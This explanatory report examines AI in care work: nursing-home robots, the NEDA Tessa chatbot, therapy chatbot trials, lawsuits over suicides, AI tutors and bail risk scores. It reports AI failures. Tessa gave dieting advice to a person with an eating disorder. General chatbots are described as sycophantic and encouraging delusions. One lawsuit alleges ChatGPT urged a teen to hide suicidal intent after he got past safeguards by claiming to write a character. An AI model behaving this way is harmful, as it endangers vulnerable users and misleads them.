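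Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, also used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bedsores. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports reductions of 26% in bedsores and 7% in falls at night. Monitoring could plausibly reduce the use of restraints, because staff have less reason to restrain a resident if a sensor alerts them when that person gets up. Mobility robots, which help residents move about, were associated with more falls. These falls are a real harm, but they may have increased because residents were walking more.

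None of this proves that robots were the cause, because homes that buy robots may simply be better run. In their 2026 study, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of robots by using differences in prefectures' subsidies, with 2017 data on 857 homes. Each prefecture, rather than a home's management, planned how many robots to subsidise, from none to more than one per home. If the plan affects staffing *only* by leading homes to adopt robots, any difference in staffing associated with the plan must be due to the robots.

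The calculation divides the difference in staffing by the difference in robot adoption. Suppose one prefecture plans to subsidise half a robot more per home than another. On the study's estimates, the share of homes with a robot would be about 21 percentage points higher there, and homes would have about 6% more care workers on average. Since the larger subsidy would change the decision of only 21 in every 100 homes, the effect on each of those homes would be 6/0.21, or about 28%. The table compares this method with a comparison of similar homes with and without robots.

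| Estimated difference with robots | Ordinary comparison | Using subsidy differences |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% (not significant) |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | +8% | about double |

The economists suggest that the ordinary comparison hides the benefit because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That may be so, but the estimates in the last column are hard to believe as effects of robots alone. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, in a year when the most common robot was a monitoring device. (The researchers also treat their logarithmic estimates as percentages, which understates the large ones. Converted exactly, the number of care workers on flexible contracts would nearly triple, not double.)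 The method fails if prefectures that planned more robots also helped their homes in other ways. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and adjusted for some other subsidies, but they could not rule out such help.

More staff does not necessarily mean more care, either. The government fixes the prices homes can charge, and the study found no significant effect of robots on revenue growth. A home could hardly pay a dozen extra people out of the same income unless many of them worked short hours. The researchers had no data on hours and acknowledge that the total amount of work may not have changed.

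The result on retention is also uncertain. About a third of managers considered retention a problem, and the subsidy method suggests that robots made them 26 percentage points less likely to do so. But the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 50 points.

### Sensors, lifting machines and companions

Much of the disagreement with Wright comes from grouping different devices together. In 2017, 14.9% of the homes had monitoring robots, while 3.3% had lifting machines that carers do not wear, like Hug, and 2.8% had communication robots. Results for robots as a whole therefore depend heavily on monitoring robots, and none of the three robots tried at Sakura was of that type. A sensor can save staff a walk down the corridor at night, and it doesn't get in the way of hands-on care. Staff also don't have to wheel it to every resident or persuade residents to engage with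 it.

Sensors could still reduce contact. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots eased the psychological burden, and 32% said the robots reduced visits to residents' rooms. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the carer comes when the device sends an alert. A carer who looks in without an alert may notice that someone is feverish or frightened, which a sensor built to detect falls will not report. The figures for bedsores and night falls show no sign of such omission errors so far, but most of these errors would not appear in those figures.

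The disagreement about lifting is harder to settle. When the economists surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 87.6% agreed that lifting machines like Hug reduced workers' physical burden. According to Marshall, fewer than half of the care staff in homes with robots found them useful. The managers don't have to move the machines themselves, but both groups may be right, because a machine can spare a carer's back while taking up time and reducing contact with residents.

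The economists' findings on job quality are closer to Wright's than their tone suggests. Lee told The Robot Report that homes with robots wanted more part-time, less experienced staff and fewer experienced ones. The economists call this flexible work, whereas Wright warned that robots would make care work less secure and less valued. He also expected robots to make it easier to bring in migrant carers, by helping with language and cultural barriers. Homes with robots did employ foreign workers more often in 2017 (20.8% against 14.3%), but the subsidy method gave no evidence that the robots were the reason.

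Lee and colleagues also found that as robots took over particular tasks, carers put more of their effort into "human touch" work. At Sakura, carers spent some of that effort looking after the robots. Whether a device frees time for residents probably depends on how much attention it needs, and a home could measure that before buying.

### Adoption and newer machines

The share of nursing homes with any robot rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% in the 2017 sample. A 2019 study of more than 9,000 facilities found a share of only about 10%, but this may not reflect a decline, because surveys of the whole care sector include day centres and home-care services. All of these figures count homes that have robots, and some of those robots may be unused. Eggleston and colleagues describe care robots as relatively common in Japan by 2026, though their own adoption figures are nine years old.

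A researcher writing in Asia Times (2026) still sees a big gap between staged demonstrations of care robots and everyday reality. Trials of humanoid robots are starting in other work, such as baggage handling at Tokyo's Haneda airport.

The studies of Japanese homes used data from 2022 or earlier, before companies could build current language models into companion robots. A robot that converses well might hold residents' attention without a carer beside it, but someone would still have to clean it, move it and put it away. Residents might also become attached to it more often than they did to the robot seal, which could only cry and wriggle. Staff would then have to decide, as they did with Ito, whether a person who prefers the robot's company is content or withdrawing.

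## Chatbots in place of counsellors

Japanese nursing homes bought robots to help their carers, but in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed a helpline staffed by people and promoted a chatbot called Tessa instead. It withdrew Tessa less than a week after the public radio network NPR reported the plan, because the chatbot had given a user advice on losing weight.

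### The NEDA helpline

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. A few paid staff ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders.

After the pandemic began, calls and messages more than doubled, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. NEDA's managers argued that the volunteers were not trained for such crises, and that the calls exposed the charity to legal liability and higher insurance premiums. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days.

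The paid staff voted four to none for a union. The federal labour board certified the result on 27 March 2023 (NLRB, *National Eating Disorders Association*, 2023). Four days later NEDA told its five helpline staff that they would lose their jobs in June and that it expected to switch to Tessa around the start of that month.

NEDA denies that the union had anything to do with the decision. The union filed a charge of unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain, recorded in NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), and a second charge in May. It then withdrew both, so the board never ruled on them. The rise in demand was real and began before the union existed, so it may well explain why NEDA wanted to change the helpline, but it does not explain why NEDA told the staff that week.

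In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa gave her tips on healthy eating and, when she asked for more detail, a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, though many people could read it without harm. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity disabled the chatbot within 24 hours, on 30 May.

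In March, NEDA's chief executive told volunteers in the same email that the helpline would end and that there would be a "pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". Yet in June she said people may have conflated two separate decisions, one about the helpline and one about Tessa. Two years later, researchers working on a similar chatbot knew of no public use of Tessa since.

### The Tessa that researchers had tested

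A team of psychologists had developed Tessa with money from NEDA. The chatbot delivered an eight-session course on body image based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The sessions came in a fixed order, and people had written all the replies in advance.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial of this version with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Tessa and the others stayed on a waiting list. After six months, worries about weight and shape had fallen about a fifth of a standard deviation further among Tessa's users than in the waiting-list group, a small effect. Tessa's users were also more likely to have remained free of an eating disorder, but the groups did not differ in depression or anxiety.

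Scripted replies could still be harmful. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers read more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. When one user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight, Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. The reply was scripted on the assumption that any answer would be healthy. After rewriting many replies like this, the developers found only minor errors in the remaining half or so of the comments.

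Each reviewer received 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month and needed at most two hours to read them, or less than two seconds a line. Text messages are short, but at that speed the reviewers were skimming. They also read the transcripts up to a month after the conversations, so they could protect future users but not the woman who had just received a bad reply.

The version Maxwell used could also write new replies, because in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Cass's founder told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA says that nobody told it about the change and that it would have refused. Either way, the trial's results did not apply to the new feature.

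The generative feature may not explain every complaint. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass says this text was part of the script, but the psychologist who led Tessa's development denies that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it already contained an AI algorithm. According to Chan and colleagues, however, that algorithm only judged whether a comment was positive or negative so that Tessa could pick a suitable reply. A mistake at that step could make Tessa choose the wrong prepared reply but not compose a new one.

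The users had changed as well. The developers had screened out women who already had an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. In 2023 NEDA was closing the helpline and sending people to Tessa instead.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with mental illness comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on example dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. One of them, Nicholas Jacobson, had also worked on the scripted Tessa. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another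 four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. More importantly, the users improved significantly more than the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

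Jacobson called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial could not test this, because nobody in it was assigned to a therapist. It also could not show that Therabot's training in therapy accounted for the results, because the comparison group was on a waiting list and so missed out on attention of any kind.

A later trial casts some doubt on the value of that training. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a different therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to neither. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the control group, and the therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. The trial was a small pilot and could have missed a modest advantage. ReachMD describes another 2026 trial in which people who used conversational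 AI reported higher well-being three months after treatment than people who had seen a therapist face to face. That result is surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Staff overseeing Therabot stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages in total, so these 28 interventions are probably too few to explain the average improvement in symptoms.

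They matter much more for judging safety, which depends on rare events. The trial tested Therabot with a team ready to act, and nobody knows how those 28 moments would have ended without that team. The sample was also small, so even if none of 106 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3 in 100.

This kind of monitoring would be hard to maintain for everyone who might use such a chatbot. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If all 1,600 used Therabot as the trial's participants did, they would send about 400,000 messages over the same period, and the provider would have to step in about 420 times. Software could pick out the messages that need attention, but the provider would then depend on the software to detect a crisis.

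Michael Heinz, the study's first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". By July 2026 Therabot was in beta testing, and more trials in clinics were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so they have a financial interest in its success, but they still argue for oversight by clinicians.

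### General chatbots and people in crisis

People who confide in ChatGPT on their own have no study team monitoring them. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Chancellor and colleagues (2025) compared the behaviour of general models such as GPT-4o with what good therapists do. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded badly to some critical symptoms, for example by encouraging delusional thinking.

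Moore and colleagues think the likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. This is a problem in therapy because a therapist must sometimes tell a client that a belief is false. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The researchers concluded that such models should not replace therapists, partly because the bond between therapist and client depends on the therapist being a person with something at stake.

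The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* summarises two other studies. In one, companion chatbots often failed to recognise or properly address signs of a crisis. In the other, general chatbots that people used as therapists frequently missed suicidal thinking.

Failure rates from these tests would not apply to the chatbots of late 2026, because companies have since replaced the models. Kuta's encouraging result for ChatGPT does not settle whether chatbots are safe either. A chatbot can make the average user less depressed and still fail the few who are in danger, and those failures would hardly change the average scores that a trial compares.

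Even a low failure rate could affect many people. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* cites an estimate that 1.2 million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If chatbots responded badly to 1% of them, they would fail 12,000 people a week.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over suicides. Their complaints quote long private conversations that no experiment would reproduce, but present only the families' side, using evidence chosen to support it.

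The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* summarises the complaint his parents filed that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued.

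OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of service, which required parental consent at his age, and had bypassed its safeguards by saying he was writing a character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both sides' counts could be accurate, since some of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide may have been those referrals.

The allegation about the flags is the most troubling because, if the Raines are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger but the company had no arrangement for anyone to respond in time. In the Therabot trial, a warning reached a person who could act on it.

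The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, make a similar claim. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities before he died 23 days later. They want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. The case is at a very early stage. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, announced it in October along with two other new suits against OpenAI.

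Seven other families sued in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to hospital care. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. So far, the courts have had to decide how to organise these cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 ruling in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult who killed his mother and himself. A federal judge let his estate's suit proceed alongside a suit by his mother's estate. A state court had consolidated the mother's case with a dozen others. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT caused either death.

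Causation will be hard to prove in any of these cases. Suicide usually has several causes, and with so many people using chatbots, some users would have died by suicide whatever the software wrote. The lawsuits therefore cannot show how often chatbots cause deaths, but they could establish what OpenAI knew about a particular user and whether it could have acted.

### The Illinois law

On 1 August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars the use of AI to provide therapy. According to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, the act forbids AI from interacting directly with patients, making therapeutic decisions or creating treatment plans. The head of the state's licensing department said that people deserved care from "real, qualified professionals" (Open Minds, *Illinois Enacts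 Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*).

Licensed therapists may still use AI for office work and support. Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy* lists the permitted uses as scheduling, billing, keeping records, organising referrals and analysing anonymised data. Ceriotti and Fowler, lawyers who summarised the law for practitioners, add that a therapist must get a client's informed consent before using AI on the client's information, and that a violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

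The law seems to rule out a service like Therabot even if staff watch the messages, because the software still talks to the patient. It therefore goes further than requiring a human in the loop, because a therapist has to conduct the therapy. That would rule out services with only nominal human review, but also ones supervised as carefully as Therabot was.

The law is likely to have less effect on general chatbots, because a person in distress can open ChatGPT without anyone calling the conversation therapy. This also makes the law hard to enforce. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* let the state's licensing department investigate suspected violations. The department can easily find a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it usually can't see private conversations unless someone complains.

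### When the alternative is no help

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, and nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment when they joined the trial. If a chatbot helps such people even a little, withholding it because a good therapist would do better leaves them worse off.

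Evidence from waiting lists gives this argument some support. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) studied 60 Australians waiting for eating disorder treatment. Half spent 30 minutes with a scripted chatbot, and the other half received online information sheets on the same topics. Over three months, eating disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety fell further in the chatbot group, with small to moderate effects.

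When treatment became available, 28 of the 30 people in the chatbot group started it, compared with 21 of the 30 who had received the sheets. This is encouraging because a chatbot could easily have made people feel they no longer needed a therapist. But the difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer person in the chatbot group had started treatment. The trial also excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Its chatbot could give only prepared replies, which the former patients and clinicians who helped design it had considered the safest choice.

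The argument is much weaker when an institution removes a human service to make room for the chatbot. NEDA's helpline was slow, but it answered 54% of first contacts at once. If each of its 70,000 users made one first contact, about 38,000 people a year reached a person immediately. One volunteer asked why NEDA could not have both: a chatbot to screen people at any hour and direct emergencies to a crisis line, and a helpline for those who wanted to talk to somebody. That would have addressed the delays and kept what already worked, though NEDA would still have had to pay the staff and carry the legal risk.

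Maxwell's conversation with Tessa suggests that a chatbot can also be worse than no help. The danger is greatest for people in crisis, who may also be the least able to recognise bad advice. But banning specialised chatbots could push some of these people towards general-purpose chatbots, which offer neither a trained team nor a tested way of reaching one. A regulator could instead allow therapy chatbots only if their providers test each new version and have enough staff to respond when a user is in danger. These conditions would raise costs, so the chatbots could reach fewer people.

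## AI tutors and mentors for students

NEDA closed its helpline, but schools have more often added software alongside their teachers. The software has taken over some parts of a tutor's work more readily than others. A tutor helps a student with a subject, often for an hour at a time, while a mentor takes an interest in a young person's life over months or years. Both pass on knowledge, but they also notice when a student is stuck, expect more of students than the students expect of themselves, and keep going when a student stops trying or replying.

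So far software has mainly taken on the teaching: it explains, sets problems and corrects answers. *Brief but Impactful* (2026) describes a programme at an American middle school that divides the work in this way. A program called MATHia taught mathematics to 191 pupils in two sessions a week, while 17 university students joined by video as tutors. The tutors had instructions to give priority to pupils who were idle or making little progress, who may be the least likely to ask for help. Alpha School goes further. It uses AI platforms to deliver academic lessons and keeps adults there only to help students use them, according to Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*

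### "Ed" in Los Angeles

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed. It was meant to provide grades, attendance, bus schedules and links to outside learning resources, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Lessons for Ed-Tech Companies in LAUSD’s Far-Reaching AI Experiment*. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised that Ed would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" (Education Week, 2024).

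The supplier was AllHere, a Boston startup. Its earlier technology included an automated service that texted parents to improve their children's attendance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A charismatic L.A. educator, a connected consultant and the FBI probe* (2026). The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years. By June AllHere had laid off most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off. The district had spent nearly $3 million in three months, according to PACE, a research centre on Californian education. A whistleblower from AllHere had also raised concerns about how the company handled student data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024.

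That November, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million by inflating the company's revenue and customer numbers. She has pleaded not guilty. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho’s big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026) reports that the court repeatedly postponed her hearings, most recently after a September 2025 request for time for the two sides to discuss a resolution. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, in an investigation that sources connected to the AllHere contract. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had filed no charges in that investigation when WLRN's *South Florida ties to AllHere and ex-Miami schools chief revealed* (2026) appeared in March.

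The collapse and the criminal case don't show whether Ed helped students, since a failing company can still make a good chatbot. Ed ran for about three months and never fully launched, and a district spokesperson refused to say how well it had worked or how many people had used it. The district paid for a large experiment that produced no public results. Its policy has since changed sharply. In September 2026, officials announced that software now blocks all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

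### Practising with a chatbot

Much better evidence comes from a randomised trial at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In the autumn of 2023, the researchers assigned about 50 classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to one of three arms for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without any help.

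The three groups differed only in the practice period. One had its textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct answer and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

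The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of the group without AI.

| | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points, calculated from the standard error. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users' exam scores were indistinguishable from the textbook group's. Its safeguards largely prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

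GPT Base answered practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues tested this by matching each exam problem to its practice problem. Where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, students with GPT Base did worse in practice, but there was no sign that these errors lowered their scores on the matching exam problems. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, so the most likely explanation is that students copied answers and missed the practice. If so, a more accurate model would not solve the problem and might make copying more tempting.

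The students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. A school that relied on students' opinions would have kept both chatbots. Unlike the endoscopists in Poland, the students had no earlier performance to compare themselves with.

The trial doesn't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' notes. Because of those notes, the guarded version still depended on human work, which teachers did before the lesson instead of during it. The exam came directly after practice, so the results don't show what the students remembered a month later.

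*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with money or another reward at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations over textbook material alone. Students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own.

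The two trials differ in the students' age, the subject and the AI, any of which could explain the contrast. Grading seems to be another important difference. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so copying an answer earned marks. Students who use a chatbot only to prepare for an exam gain nothing from an answer they don't understand. Schools may therefore do as much good by changing what they grade as by restricting the chatbot.

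### Advising the tutor

In Bastani's trial, a teacher still taught the topic and stayed in the room, but GPT Base replaced some of the students' own effort because, unlike a good tutor, it did not hold back the answer. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help human tutors learn to hold back answers.

Tutor CoPilot is software for people who tutor by online chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, based on how experienced teachers reason about such mistakes. The suggestions appear only on request, and the tutor decides whether to use them, edit them, ask for others or ignore them. The pupil never sees the tool.

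The trial ran for seven weeks in the spring of 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly chose which of 783 tutors got access. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 over 4,136 sessions. The main measure was the "exit ticket", a short test that a pupil must pass before moving to the next lesson. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access and in 62% when the tutor did not.

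The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among pupils of lower-rated tutors, and from 61% to 68% among pupils of less experienced ones. The benefit shrank as tutors' ratings and experience increased. Tutors with access to the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave generic praise less often, which fits the idea that the tool supplied expertise the weaker tutors lacked. The tool costs about $20 a year per tutor, far less than coaching.

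Wang and colleagues estimate that a session was 14 percentage points more likely to end in a pass when the tutor used the tool. Since access alone raised the pass rate by 4 points, tutors must have used the tool in only about three sessions in ten (4/14). Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" for the pupils and had to simplify them.

Exit tickets measure what a pupil can do at the end of a lesson. Wang and colleagues had planned to measure year-end mathematics scores, but pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, which blurred the comparison. They found no significant gain in those scores, and estimate that a full year with the tool might add a tiny 0.024 standard deviations. Pupils' ratings of how much their tutor cared did not change either, though pupils who keep changing tutors have little chance to form a view.

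The trial supports giving AI to inexperienced tutors, but it does not show that the tutors were necessary, because no pupils worked with the AI alone. Helping teachers also does not always help their students. FutureEd describes a 2026 draft paper in which Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, and others followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little effort, and that the quality suffered. Other researchers have yet to review the draft, but the worry is reasonable, because teachers can copy lesson plans from AI much as students copy answers.

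### Human and AI tutors compared

Two recent trials compare human tutors with AI ones more directly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor had to approve each of LearnLM's messages and could edit or replace it.

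Pupils then answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The 95% interval for LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the lead may not be real. LearnLM also had a human editor, who may account for part of the result.

The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with at most a trivial change. The team reports five factual errors (0.1%), which it found by having the tutors review the messages they had edited or rewritten. The count therefore leaves out any error that a tutor approved, and those are the errors that a check for automation bias would look for first.

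Tutors changed the pace in 44.3% of their edits, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. They adjusted the tone in another 19.5%. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Engineers could easily supply that record. It is harder to judge from text alone when a 14-year-old has had enough, although the human tutors were working from the same text.

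Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutoring without a human editor in *StudentBench*. They recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to prepare for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did. It raised them by 0.6 points less than human tutoring, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 points more. The results were close enough to count as equivalent overall and in the quantitative section, but not in the verbal section.

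A human tutor typically costs $75 an hour and an AI session as little as 7 cents, so the result is a strong argument for AI where the alternative is no tutor. The study should be repeated elsewhere, because it comes from Handshake AI, part of a company that recruited the participants through its own platform. Its design also favours software in one respect, because it excluded people who left sessions unfinished, made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. This is a sensible way to measure teaching, but it removes the students who most need a tutor to notice their lack of engagement and keep trying.

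### Mentoring and guidance

None of these trials assigned young people to either a human or an AI mentor, so they can't show whether software can do a mentor's job. Results from an hour of test preparation are weak evidence on that question, because a mentor's influence may depend on a relationship that takes months to form.

Vu and colleagues gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both. Students rated the supposed human higher for personal connection, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, many doubted that an AI could really care about them, and some found its encouragement artificial. These doubts matter particularly for conveying expectations, because "I know you can do this" carries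 less weight when a student believes the tutor would tell everyone the same.

A person's attention also has drawbacks. Some students worked harder because they thought a human was there, but others became anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions. In interviews by Annamalai and colleagues, which Vu and colleagues review, students who used ChatGPT valued it for social advice and company without social pressure, though some found it hard to engage with emotionally. A shy student may therefore ask a chatbot for guidance they would never request from an adult, even in a crisis.

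Mentoring programmes have begun to use AI under tight rules. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports on AI-supported online mentoring for disadvantaged students. The AI could not give answers, a restriction similar to GPT Tutor's, and had to focus on strategy and reflection. There were also rules for passing on safety concerns. The researchers conclude that this design can help students manage their own learning, and call for longer follow-up and research on how human oversight affects the results.

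Text messages are a more modest form of guidance. AllHere's messages to parents dealt with attendance, and a college can similarly use a chatbot to remind applicants about forms and deadlines. Software suits this work because it can detect a missed day or an unsent form in the records at once and send reminders as often as necessary. But a mentor can do more than repeat a reminder. A student may have stopped attending because of illness, debt or bullying, and a mentor can ask why, then change the plan or find someone who can help. To test whether an AI could do the same, researchers would have to include students who stopped replying in their results, since a mentor's persistence matters most for them.

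## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts cannot check a decision to jail someone against its outcome, because nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Many American judges make these decisions with the help of a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge may reject the score, so much of the research is about how often judges do so, in which cases, and whether they are right.

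Many courts use the scores soon after an arrest, when a judge often decides within minutes whether to release someone on a promise to return or to set money bail. People who can't pay stay in jail before any conviction. They may lose their jobs, and they are more likely to plead guilty. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500.

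### How a score is built

Most of these scores are sums of points. McKay reproduces one that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, a set of 12 yes-or-no questions. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the judge saw only the category. Suppose a defendant already had a case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and less than a year at a local address (2). The total would be 13, or moderate risk. If staff also could not verify that the defendant had enough to live on, one more point would raise the category to high risk.

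The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, also adds up points. Its designers derived the weights from about 750,000 past cases, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local considerations, such as a county's resources, to recommend either release or cash bail. This formula is a policy choice rather than a prediction, so two counties could give a defendant the same scores but recommend different things.

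Courts have used COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole. It is harder to describe because its seller, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), discloses little about how it works. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is much simpler, close to a weighted sum.

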